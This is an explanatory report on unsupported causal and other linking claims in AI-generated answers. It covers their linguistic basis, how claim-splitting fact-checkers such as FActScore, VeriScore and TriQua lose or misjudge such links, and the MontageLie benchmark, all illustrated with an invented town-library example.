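# Unsupported Bridging Claims in Otherwise Accurate AI Explanations

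## What an unsupported bridging claim is

When large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in prose, they link facts by stating that one thing caused another, came after it, or proves it. An unsupported bridging claim is a link that the available evidence does not establish, even though the facts it connects may be correct. Researchers usually classify it as "hallucination", a broad term that also covers invented facts.

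This report uses an invented example throughout. A source records that a town library extended its opening hours in January 2023, that a bus stop opened outside the building in February, and that visits rose 18% that year. Asked how the library fared, a chatbot answers: "The library extended its hours in January 2023 and, as a result, visits rose 18%." The source supports both the extension and the rise, but nothing in it indicates that one caused the other. The answer also leaves out the bus stop, which the source mentions and which could explain the rise instead.

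### Definitions

A bridging claim, or link for short, is a claim that relates two other statements in an answer, for example as cause, purpose, sequence, identity or evidence. It is unsupported if the chosen body of evidence neither states nor entails it. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. For example, "visits rose 18%" entails "visits rose". The library source does not entail the link, because someone can accept everything in the source and still believe that the bus stop brought in the new visitors.

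Whether a claim is unsupported depends on the chosen body of evidence, which might be one document, a set of search results, or everything a fact-checker can find. In a wider search, other sources may support a link that the document doesn't. An unsupported claim may also be true.

A fabrication is an invented particular, such as a person, number, event, quotation or reference that does not exist. The library answer contains none, but it would have if the chatbot had cited a visitor survey that nobody carried out. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also puts fabricated entities in a separate category from logical inconsistencies. But Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, label a sentence "Fabricated" if the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not support it. Under their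 scheme the library link would probably count as "Fabricated", even though the chatbot invented no particular. This difference in definitions can distort comparisons of error rates across papers.

### Kinds of link

Links differ in what they assert. The table gives an invented specimen of each main kind, all built on the library source.

| Content of the link | Wording in an answer | What the source lacks |
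|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Visits rose because the library stayed open longer." | Any reason for the rise |
| Time order | "Visits began to climb once the bus stop opened." | Monthly figures; it has only a yearly one |
| Purpose | "The library extended its hours to attract more people." | The library's motive |
| Identity | "The same access project that lengthened the hours then added a bus stop." | Any sign that the two changes belong to one project |
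| Generalisation | "Longer hours bring people into libraries." | Any other library |
| Evidence for a conclusion | "Visits rose 18%, which shows that residents had wanted longer hours." | Anything on what residents wanted |

Annotation schemes for machine-written text have names for some of these errors, such as "circumstantial inference" and "discourse link error".

A link, such as a causal claim, can also take several forms. It can have its own sentence ("The longer hours caused the rise") or be expressed by a connective such as "because" or "as a result". It can also be expressed by a phrase that functions like a connective. *GDTB* (2024), a corpus of English texts from varied genres with the relations between their parts marked, gives "this causes" as an alternative to "because". Or the order of the sentences alone can imply the link, as in "The library extended its hours in January 2023.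 Visits rose 18% that year."

Even a single clause can imply a link. In *Clause-internal coherence*, the linguist Jerry Hobbs compares two reports of a road accident in Marina del Rey. If the report says a car hit "a jogger", readers assume that the person was out jogging and that this had something to do with the accident. They make no such assumption if it says "a professor". Similarly, an answer saying that "the newly accessible library" had 18% more visitors would imply that the improved access caused the increase.

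Only some connectives make factual claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an automatic checker of summaries to treat a bare "In summary," as having no factual content and to pass it. "As a result" looks like the same sort of filler, but it asserts that one thing caused another, which can be false.

### How two sentences convey a cause that no word states

Linguists use "Max fell. John pushed him." as a standard example of a link made by juxtaposition. Nearly everyone understands that the push came first and caused the fall, although the text contains no "because" and reports the events in reverse order. Wilson and Sperber, in *Pragmatics and Time*, point to the same effect in "John dropped the glass. It broke." They observe that the meanings of the sentences don't encode the causal relation, so the hearer has to supply it.

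Researchers have studied for decades how hearers infer the connection between sentences. Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, defined the relations between successive parts of a text by the inferences a reader can draw from each part. In a later essay, Hobbs asks what "the blank space" between two sentences conveys, and answers that readers look for the best explanation of why the two are next to each other. Since sentences mostly describe events and states, readers mostly find the relations that hold among events and states in the world. One may cause or enable another, set the scene for it, resemble it, contrast with it, or violate an expectation it created.

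Lascarides and Asher, in *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, formalized the Max example in logic in the early 1990s. Their rules are defeasible, meaning they normally hold but can be overridden. Under one rule, Narration, the events in any two connected clauses happened in the order they are told, unless there is information to the contrary. Under another, if a clause about x falling is connected to a clause about y pushing x, then normally the push caused the fall. A further principle, which has no exceptions, is that effects never precede their causes. For Max and John the two defaults conflict, since Narration puts the fall first and the push rule puts the push first. Lascarides and Asher resolve the conflict by specificity, just as "penguins do not fly" overrides "birds fly" when the bird is a penguin. The push rule takes precedence because it applies only to connected clauses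 of a certain kind. Another rule then yields the relation they call Explanation, in which the second sentence explains the first. With "Max stood up. John greeted him" no causal rule applies, so Narration holds and readers take the events in order.

The rules are defeasible, so context can cancel the result. In *Inferring Discourse Relations in Context*, Lascarides, Asher and Oberlander put the same two sentences, unchanged, into a longer story. John and Max are at the edge of a cliff, and John strikes Max on the neck. Max falls, John pushes him, and Max rolls over the edge. Here the blow explains the fall, and the push comes afterwards.

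Lascarides and Asher's *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory* treats the causal link as part of the text, not just something the reader imagines. The theory calls this link Explanation and counts it as content of the two-sentence text, just like the fall and the push. If that is right, a chatbot can make a causal claim by putting one sentence after another, without a word like "because".

Such links are also very common, at least in newspapers. The Penn Discourse Treebank is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators marked the relations between clauses and sentences. Where two neighbouring sentences had no explicit connective, the annotators decided whether they could infer a relation and, if so, wrote in the best connective. In an example from the *PDTB annotation manual*, one sentence reports a coming increase in Las Vegas hotel rooms, the next predicts nearly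 18,000 new jobs, and the annotators put "so" between them. The second version of the corpus has 18,459 explicit connectives. In the 22,141 annotated cases without one, annotators could insert a connective in 16,053 (about 73%) and found no relation in only 254 (about 1%). These counts exclude implicit relations across paragraph breaks and between sentences that are not neighbours. *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019) added about 13,000 more relations, explicit and implicit. Many of the implicit relations are not causal, and business journalism is not chatbot prose, but a reader who takes two adjacent sentences to be related is following the normal practice of the language.

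The annotators' method can also expose an unstated link. A reader can insert "so" or "because" between the two sentences. If the passage still means what it seemed to mean before, the link was already there and can be checked against the evidence like any other claim. One weakness of the method is that more than one relation may fit. Lascarides and Asher point out that in "Max took an aspirin. He was sick," the sickness is both the circumstance in which Max took the pill and his reason for taking it.

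### Truth, support and inference

In arguments about bridging claims, people often confuse three questions, even though answering one does not answer the others: whether the link is true, whether the source supports it, and whether a competent reader could infer it.

*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in machine-written summaries, shows that a claim can be true without being supported by its source. If a passage states that water has a smell, the benchmark counts a summary stating that water is odorless as a hallucination, because the benchmark measures adherence to the input. A summary that repeated the passage's false claim would be faithful.

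Readers can infer a claim from a text whether or not the claim is true. Lascarides and Asher discuss a short text stating that number theory contains unsolvable problems and then offering a famous conjecture about prime numbers as an instance. Any reader sees at once that the second sentence is meant as an example of the first, even without knowing whether the conjecture really is unsolvable. A reader who has worked out what a text conveys can easily feel that they have also judged whether it is true. Conversely, a claim can be supported but hard to infer, as when a table of figures entails a conclusion that takes hours of arithmetic to find.

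How often unsupported content turns out to be true seems to vary a good deal. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), people used Wikipedia and Google to check summaries containing material that was not in the source. The share of additions from outside the source that were factual was 6.6% for one system, BERTS2S, and 2.2% for another, PTGEN, so "unsupported" was a fair stand-in for "false" with systems like those. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. The document alone supported 74% of the sentences. Another 9% went beyond the document but held up when the annotators consulted outside sources, and 12% went beyond it and did not hold up. About three in seven of the sentences that went beyond the document without contradicting it were therefore correct. The two studies used different texts and categories,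 so they do not establish a trend, and neither counted links separately from other additions. Still, it would be unwise to treat a link's lack of support as proof that it is wrong, or to accept an unsupported link because it happens to be true.

### Hard cases

The definition of entailment gives readers a way to test whether a source entails a link. They can add to the source a sentence that denies the link, then check whether the result contradicts itself. The sentence "The new visitors all came by bus, at times when the library had always been open" is consistent with the three library facts, so the source does not entail that the longer hours raised visits.

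A claim can also be supported under this test without anyone having stated it. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a document reports that Eugene, in the United States, will host the 2021 athletics world championships and that the 2007 event in Osaka "was also awarded without a bidding process". The summary says that this was not the first time. The document doesn't say so directly, but denying it would contradict the document, so the link is supported.

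A link can be true even if the source doesn't support it. Suppose a library survey, unknown to the chatbot, later establishes that the extra visits all fell in the new evening hours. The chatbot's answer was right, but it is still unsupported by the original source, which gave no grounds for it. It is supported by the source and the survey together. These two judgments are consistent as long as whoever applies the label also names the evidence.

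An inference that everyone would draw is a harder case. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that parents rescued their boy from a pit before firefighters arrived. In the summary, the parents "jumped in" and pulled him out. That is the natural picture, but the report would read the same if they had lowered a ladder, so by the test, "jumped in" is unsupported.

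The case is harder when the source itself reads "Max fell. John pushed him," and the answer states that Max fell *because* John pushed him. The cliff story suggests that the cause does not strictly follow. However, Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of every document, and they include pragmatic knowledge, which covers how speakers convey more than their words mean. If the source conveys the cause by ordinary pragmatic means, an annotator could fairly call the answer supported. But knowledge that pushes make people fall looks like knowledge of the world, which Ding and colleagues keep separate. Lascarides and Asher describe their push rule as a mixture of the two. The field's favourite example is therefore a borderline case, and annotation guidelines have to stipulate how to label such cases.

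A hedge changes what a claim means, and so what would support it. If "The longer hours may have contributed to the rise" means only that nothing in the source rules this out, the source supports it, but the claim is almost uninformative. "The longer hours probably caused the rise" is unsupported because the source gives no basis for judging how likely that is. Even "may have" can mislead if the answer mentions the hours as a possible cause and omits the bus stop, because this suggests that the hours were the only candidate. A checker should test the claim with its hedge included, and then look at which possibilities the answer left out.

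Annotators disagree most predictably about common knowledge, since what is common depends on who is reading. One document in Ding and colleagues' collection records that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. The summary takes this to mean winning the Masters Tournament, an identity link that is obvious to golfers but opaque to other readers. Ding and colleagues object that a widely used annotation framework relies on a "generic hearer" without specifying what this hearer knows. They add a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document does not entail by itself but does entail when combined with knowledge of the outside world. The annotator has to attach a web page from a reliable outside source as proof. The library link would not qualify merely because longer hours usually attract visitors, since a general tendency does not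 entail that longer hours attracted visitors in this town in this year.

### Whether a likely inference is a hallucination

Researchers who agree on all these cases may still disagree about whether to call a likely but unstated inference a hallucination. *Averaging Bias* uses a strict standard. Its checker must fail any sentence that makes "unsupported inferences", may accept only what the source directly supports or trivially entails, and must fail the sentence when in doubt. The argument for strictness is that people read a source-based summary to learn what the source establishes, and the source does not establish an inference that context can cancel.

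Ehud Reiter, who works on computer-generated text, sets a similarly strict standard on different grounds. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter counts as a hallucination anything that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the text is literally true. The example is a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts." Both statements are true, but together they suggest that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he scored his points for the other team. Under this definition, an unsupported link that happened to be correct would not be a hallucination, though the strict checker would still flag it. Reiter leaves open how to treat inferences that are likely but not guaranteed, which turn up in machine-written notes of medical consultations.

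*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case, that models should treat implications as entailed because people communicate through them. If Kim, having read some peer reviews, "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake", a reader learns that Kim found the reviews unpleasant. On this view, a system that marks that inference as unsupported has failed to understand the sentence. The paper distinguishes explicit entailment, which follows from the words and grammar, from implied entailment, which takes a further step such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or a grasp of conversational habits. Its dataset, INLI, pairs 10,000 short premises with 40,000 statements, each labelled as explicit, implied, neutral or contradictory. Such a dataset seems to be needed, since a model trained on SNLI, a standard older dataset, recognised 94% of the explicit entailments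 in INLI but only 50% of the implied ones.

INLI offers encouraging but limited evidence that readers share these inferences. On a sample of 200 pairs, a majority of each pair's three annotators agreed with the dataset's label 93.5% of the time. However, the annotators were the paper's six authors, who had discussed practice examples together beforehand. Some of the labels are also generous. Havaldar and colleagues define an entailed statement as definitely correct given the premise. In one example, a colleague asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and she replies that she "could do with a stiff drink". The dataset labels the statement that she hopes to spend time with that colleague as entailed, although she might prefer to drink alone. Havaldar and colleagues concede that an implication may follow for some readers and not for others, and that a dataset built from conversations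 and social situations may transfer poorly to formal, medical or legal prose.

A reader commenting on Reiter's post makes a better argument against strictness, which is that nobody could make a meaningful factual statement without common-sense inferences, such as that a patient has exactly one heart. The same reader points out that it is safe to infer insulin dependence from type 1 diabetes in a patient's record but not from type 2, and only a checker with some medical knowledge would notice the difference.

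Several groups have responded by adding labels between faithful and unfaithful. *FaithBench* has a "benign" label for hallucinations that common sense or world knowledge supports and that readers accept or even welcome, but Ding and colleagues find the definition too vague to apply consistently. Koupaee and colleagues mark a sentence as ambiguous when reasonable interpretations lead to opposite verdicts. Linguists working with them found 131 such sentences among 770 from meeting summaries, and traced 29% of the 131 to implicit reasoning. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, automatic evaluators agreed better with the human labels, which suggests that some of the apparent error in such evaluations is disagreement over the rules. In Ding and colleagues' data, more of GPT-5's sentences fell into the uncertain classes (16%) than were plainly unfaithful (6%).

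A separate label for the middle ground seems better, because a hospital and a travel site could then set different standards for which inferences to accept without making the count inaccurate. The library answer would still be unsupported. Havaldar and colleagues want to accept inferences where one reading is clearly the most likely, as with Kim and the cheesecake, but the library source gives two possible causes, a month apart, and no reason to prefer either.

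## Splitting an answer into claims without losing the links

Most automatic checkers of long answers use a procedure called decompose-then-verify. They split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and compare each claim with evidence separately. This works well for catching a wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph, but less well for checking links between pieces of information, because splitting the answer can remove a link before any checking begins.

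### The procedure

Tools differ in the details, but a full version has six steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims. This step is decomposition, and a language model usually does it.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It extended its hours" becomes "The town library extended its hours".
3. Discard whatever nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
4. Search a body of evidence, such as Wikipedia or the web, for passages relevant to each claim.
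5. Judge whether those passages support the claim. A language model usually does this too.
6. Average the verdicts over the whole answer.

The result is the answer's factual precision. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define it for an answer y, the list A of claims in that answer, and a body of evidence C:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a)

Here |A| is the number of claims, the sum runs over every claim a, and s(a) is 1 if C supports the claim and 0 if it does not. If the evidence supports 24 of an answer's 30 claims, the answer's factual precision is 80%. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines.

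Min and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes nobody could reasonably dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the evidence does not contradict itself. The first two assumptions are doubtful for links. Annotators often disagree about inferences, as Koupaee and colleagues found with meeting summaries. And "the longer hours caused the rise" gets the same weight as "the library is in a town", although the first claim matters far more to a council deciding whether to pay for evening staff.

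### FActScore and its successors

Min and colleagues developed FActScore to check individual claims because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. In biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023, 40% of sentences did. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into claims, annotators corrected the splits, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-based PerplexityAI.

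For each system, the best automated variant of the procedure came within two percentage points of the human score. This accuracy applies to averages, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. When ChatGPT judged individual claims, it erred mostly by accepting claims that the evidence did not support. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, still splits an answer into claims, checks each one, and weights them equally.

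SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the approach beyond Wikipedia. According to *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt with some extra processing and checks the claims against search results. To stop short answers from scoring well merely by claiming little, Wei and colleagues also set a target number of supported claims, K. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

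An answer scores higher on this kind of recall when it has more supported claims, whether or not those claims explain anything. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England with high factual precision. The biography reports that Mary lost her place in the line of succession and that she became queen, but it doesn't explain how she regained her place.

Later methods mostly changed what counts as a claim. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as times and places inside them. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) first selects sentences with checkable content, then resolves ambiguities, and finally extracts claims.

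Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, added a step for links. Their model first finds the checkable part of a sentence and rewrites it to stand alone. Before extracting any claims, it lists the relations in the sentence, such as cause, time order, comparison and attribution, which the claims must then preserve. According to the paper, this listing step is missing from FActScore, VeriScore and Molecular Facts, a method discussed below. The model works one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, and Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss relations that span several sentences.

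### What can happen to "as a result"

The library answer reads: "The library extended its hours in January 2023 and, as a result, visits rose 18%." A splitter can handle the connective "as a result" in three ways.

| Treatment of the link | Claims extracted | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| It vanishes | "The library extended its hours in January 2023." "Visits rose 18%." | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| It becomes a claim of its own | The same two, plus "The longer hours caused the rise in visits." | 2 of 3 (67%) |
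| It stays inside another claim | "The library extended its hours in January 2023." "Visits rose 18% as a result of the longer hours." | 1 of 2 (50%), or 2 of 2 if the judge overlooks the link |

The answer and the source are the same in every row, so the differences in score come entirely from the splitting and the judging.

A link that stays inside a claim is easy to overlook. In "His contributions earned him recognition," the verb "earned" means that the contributions brought about the recognition, though the sentence looks like one simple fact. A judge that finds one passage about the contributions and another about an award may well pass the whole claim. Magomere and colleagues report that their system repeatedly made this type of error, treating a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepting it on partial evidence.

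The instructions to the judge can make this worse. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) lets its judge use common sense and "fill in minor gaps" in the evidence. That is sensible when the evidence uses a synonym. But with the library link, the judge needs to check the gap between two supported facts, and it may fill that gap instead because common sense suggests that longer hours bring more visitors.

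Links can also be lost at several points in the procedure. The splitter may treat "as a result" as filler, and the filter may remove links that survived the splitting. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), annotators sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers, and only those labelled as facts were split. Sentences that "connect the context" went into a category called "other", along with rhetorical questions. That category held only about 100 sentences, but a sentence such as "This is what brought the visitors back" could easily end up there.

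Filtering out opinions carries a similar risk. A rule in Liu and colleagues' prompt reduces "The innovative Company X released Product Y" to the release of the product. Under the same rule, "the library's successful extension of its hours" might become "the library extended its hours". "Successful" is partly an opinion, but it also means that the extension worked.

Implied links are the most likely to be lost. The same prompt restricts extraction to explicit information, so "The library extended its hours in January 2023. Visits rose 18% that year" yields two supported claims, even if a reader infers from their order that the longer hours caused the increase. Without this restriction, the splitter might invent implied claims, but with it, false implications go unchecked. FActScore has the same gap, which the benchmark MontageLie exploits with false accounts made of true facts.

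### Small claims and their context

Researchers have noticed that splitting loses context, but they have mostly worried about context other than the links between claims. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a tool that turns text into triples of subject, relation and object, produces one triple with only the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and puts the year and the exclusion in other triples. VeriScore keeps everything in one sentence, but then a single wrong detail makes the whole claim unsupported.

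Molecular Facts (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) and DnDScore (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze) both add context to claims after splitting. According to Liu and colleagues, their priority is to make clear which person or thing a claim is about while adding as little as possible. That would keep a checker from confusing two libraries with similar names, but it would not restore a lost link, because "Visits to the town library rose 18%" is already clear and minimal.

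TriQua handles links more directly. It represents a simple fact as a triple and attaches "qualifiers" for further details. These can include causes, reasons and sequences, as well as times, places and conditions. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the triple states that an explosion occurred at an oil storage facility, and a qualifier gives an oil leak as the cause. Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit in the score. The library answer would probably become two triples and two qualifiers, one for the date and one for the cause. Three of the four units would be supported, for a score of 75%, and the judge could mark the cause as the faulty part.

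Scoring the parts separately seems to help. Liu and colleagues ran TriQua with five language models on 157 biographies and compared its scores with scores from human labels. The average gap was between 0.079 and 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they scored each triple and its qualifiers as one claim, the gap grew to between 0.092 and 0.101. However, this comparison groups causes with dates and places. The human scores also come from FActScore's own atomic facts, so if the original annotators dropped a link, a method that dropped it too would look more accurate.

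A second experiment suggests that splitting can damage claims whose parts depend on one another. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on short claims with the evidence supplied, including claims from HoVer, a dataset in which the checker has to combine several facts. On the HoVer claims, the larger of two models had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83.9% when it checked each claim whole. Splitting the claims gave 83.6% with VeriScore's sentences, 82.8% with TriQua's structures and 77.7% with RefChecker's bare triples. They suggest that full sentences did better than TriQua's structures on these claims because sentences preserve "linguistic bridges" between facts.

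These gaps could have causes other than lost links. In this test, a claim was rejected if any of its parts was rejected, and TriQua was often too strict. The experiment also removed an advantage of splitting, which is that small claims can make better search queries. Still, the results fall in the order one would expect if links matter.

### Why checks on the splitting miss lost links

Researchers check whether their splitters work, and the results can look excellent. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors examined 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answers they came from, and only three claims were missing.

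The faithfulness figure does not detect lost links. "The library extended its hours in January 2023" and "Visits rose 18%" are both faithful to the library answer, so each would get full marks when checked separately. Only the search for missing claims could reveal the lost link, and it would do so only if the person searching counts "as a result" as a claim.

Definitions of an atomic claim do not settle that. Zhang and colleagues define one as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. A causal claim relates two events, and it is unclear whether events count as individuals. They also require that a claim cannot be split further "without loss of meaning", which could justify leaving the library sentence whole.

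Magomere and colleagues are more explicit, instructing annotators to fail a claim if it loses a causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relation in the original sentence. Three of the researchers applied the criterion that includes this rule, and four others, to the output of several splitters. All three agreed in 73.6% of cases on this criterion, the lowest rate of the five, compared with 92.9% on duplicated claims. The criterion also covers added and distorted information, so relations may not account for all the disagreement, but people evidently find it harder to judge whether a split preserves the meaning than whether it contains duplicate claims.

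Automatic quality measures can favour dropping the link. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, scores a split on three measures. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims together entail the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. Semantic entropy is higher when the claims are more varied. A model groups claims whenever one entails another, and the score is −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Huang then trains a splitter to maximise the sum of the three scores.

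Suppose a splitter extracts the two library facts and adds the link in full: "Visits rose 18% because the library extended its hours in January 2023." The link entails both facts, so all three claims fall into one group, and the entropy is 0. If the splitter drops the link, the two facts form two groups, and the entropy rises to about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Correctness is perfect either way. With Huang's default equal weights, dropping the link therefore raises the score unless completeness falls by more than 0.69.

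It should fall, since the two facts do not entail the original sentence. But Huang's completeness model was trained on incomplete splits made by deleting whole claims. Its training data would include splits with a missing link only where the splitter that produced the data had made the link a separate claim.

### How much the splitting moves the score

Huang points out that two splitters can give the same text different scores just because they produce different numbers of claims. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims from 200 long GPT-4 answers, while VeriScore extracted 10,686 from the same answers.

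Magomere and colleagues measured how such choices affect the final verdicts. In one test, a small Llama model split 249 sentences from ChatGPT biographies into claims, and a separate fact-checking model checked them. A sentence passed only if all its claims did. FActScore's prompt produced 11.1 claims per sentence, and the resulting verdicts had an F1 score of 73.7% against human labels. VeriScore's prompt produced 2.9 claims per sentence, with an F1 score of 82.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that each extra claim is another chance for the fact-checking model to reject a good sentence by mistake. Some of the extra claims were also pointless, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

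Splitting an answer too little can let errors through. DyDecomp, a method that determines when to split, produced fewer than two claims per answer on a set of long responses from Microsoft Copilot. It passed 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues' own splitter produced about 31 claims per answer and caught 50% of the unsupported answers, but passed only 61% of the supported ones. A bad link inside a very large claim would presumably be missed just as other errors are.

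Magomere and colleagues' splitter had the best average F1 score over six tests, at 71.8%, against 69.8% for VeriScore and 65.5% for FActScore. Their ablation experiments, which remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, varied the training but always kept the step that identifies relations, so they don't show whether that step improved the score.

Changing how answers are split into claims does not always change the average score. Jiang and colleagues replaced FActScore's splitting prompt with one that produces smaller claims. The score barely changed for ordinary biographies by a Mistral model, from 54.0% to 53.9%, but it fell from 83.0% to 75.9% for biographies full of trivial statements.

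The study focused mainly on those trivial biographies. Jiang and colleagues trained the Mistral model to write either obvious statements or repetitive ones, such as that a footballer is a football player and belongs to a football squad. The obvious text scored 83% on FActScore and the repetitive text 78%, compared with 54% for ordinary text. Padding an answer with safe claims raises its factual precision and hides bad links between claims.

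The proposed remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count. It never counts both a claim and another that it entails, which removes repetition. Among the sets of claims that meet this rule, it picks the one with the highest total weight. A claim's weight can be its informativeness, −log P, where P is the estimated probability of the claim given only obvious background, such as that the person exists. With this filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%.

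CORE can also keep or delete a link depending on how claims are weighted, so the same answer can score 100% or 0%. Since the full library link entails both facts, CORE can keep either the link or the pair of facts, but not both. If all claims have equal weight, it keeps the two facts and drops the link, and the answer scores 2 of 2. With informativeness weights, it keeps the link if the link's probability is lower than the product of the two facts' probabilities. Suppose the probability is 0.2 for longer hours, 0.1 for an 18% rise, and 0.005 for the full link. The product of the first two is 0.02, so CORE keeps the link and drops the facts, and the answer scores 0 of 1.

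### One bad link in a long answer

Even when an answer is split and judged perfectly, averaging can hide an unsupported link. An answer with 20 supported facts and one unsupported link has a factual precision of 20/21, or about 95%. The longer the answer, the less the link lowers the score. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4's biographies in 2023 averaged about 61 claims, and in an answer of that length one bad link lowers the score by 1.6 percentage points. But the link may be the only part of the answer that the user asked for, as when someone asks why visits rose.

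The alternative is to score whole answers by the share that contain no unsupported link. Suppose each answer has 20 links, each sound with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 20 are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so almost two thirds of answers contain at least one bad link. For 90% of answers to have no bad links, each link would have to be sound with a probability of about 99.5%.

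The share of answers free of bad links depends on whether errors occur independently. With the same rate of sound links, 95% of answers could be free of bad links if the errors all fell in the same few answers, but none would be if every answer contained exactly one. The rate for answers therefore has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the rate for links. Min and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt independence. They found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, and they attribute this partly to errors building on earlier errors.

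An all-or-nothing score gives 0 both to an answer with 67% of its claims supported and to one with 10%, so Min and colleagues chose factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. All-or-nothing scoring also compounds the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound links will reject about a third of answers with 20 sound links. It seems best to report both scores and, in each, to count links separately from other claims.

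### Modelling relations between statements

Another response to the loss of links is to judge claims together. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) builds a network of probabilities that connects an answer's claims to the passages retrieved as evidence. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 and each passage with a high one, such as 0.99. A language model then estimates whether each passage entails or contradicts a claim or another passage.

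In FactReasoner's worked example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The claim's resulting probability is 0.32, so it counts as unsupported. When a third passage contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59 and it counts as supported. On human-labeled biographies, the fuller versions of FactReasoner scored an F1 of 0.83 with a Llama model, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method of judging.

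This network connects claims to passages and passages to each other, but it does not connect claims to other claims, so FactReasoner cannot recover a cause that the splitter dropped. It could help if the causal link were kept as a separate claim. The fuller versions compare every claim with all the passages retrieved for the answer, so a passage found while checking the visitor figures might also settle whether the stated cause is right. If no passage bears on the link, its probability stays at 0.5, and FactReasoner does not count it as supported. However, the language model may label a passage as entailing a claim when the two only share a topic, and Marinescu and colleagues suspect that such errors affected some of their results. Checkers that do represent relations between claims use dependency graphs, which record the earlier claims that each claim depends on.

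### A rule for extracting links

These results suggest treating links as a separate kind of item from the start:

1. Extract the ordinary claims without their connectives, and keep the original sentence beside them.
2. For each expression that relates two claims, write a link item that names both ends and the relation: "The extension of hours in January 2023 caused the 18% rise in visits." Include verbs such as "earned" and adjectives such as "successful", and keep any hedge.
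3. Where neighbouring sentences have no connective, use the test of inserting "so" or "because", then write down any link it exposes and mark it as implied.
4. Read the claims and link items without the answer. If they could all be true while something the answer conveys was false, a claim or link is missing.
5. Judge each link on the assumption that both ends are true. Evidence for the ends alone does not support the link.
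6. Keep link items out of any filter that removes claims because one entails another.
7. Report the supported share of claims, the supported share of links, and whether the answer contains any unsupported link.

The rule covers only links that the answer conveys. An answer with 21 claims has 210 possible pairs, and checking them all would waste effort on links nobody asserted. Step 3 is the least reliable because readers differ in what they take two sentences to imply. Marking links that depend on such readings as implied lets a checker report them separately. The rule combines parts of several methods, and none of the experiments above tested the combination. Under this rule, both claims in the library answer are supported but the one link between them is not, so the answer fails.

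## Tests where every fact is true and the account is false

Researchers can test whether a checker notices bad links by giving it texts in which nothing else is wrong. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. In the paper's example, Mike hit Amy, the couple broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. If a text puts the movies first, all three events remain, but Mike now seems to have hit Amy because she went out with John.

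### How MontageLie works

MontageLie has 1,303 items. Each begins with a long source, which is either a television transcript (666 items) or a literary text (637), and a summary that serves as the true account. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, helped turn each summary into four false accounts:

1. The model split the summary into events in chronological order.
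2. An algorithm shuffled the events by a set amount.
3. The model wrote a new account one event at a time, under the instruction that each new event happened after the earlier ones.
4. The model retold the true and false accounts in another narrative style, such as flashback, without changing their meaning.

The retellings matter because the order of telling can differ from the order of events. "Max fell. John pushed him" gives the events in reverse order without misleading anyone, so a good checker should accept a true story told in flashback.

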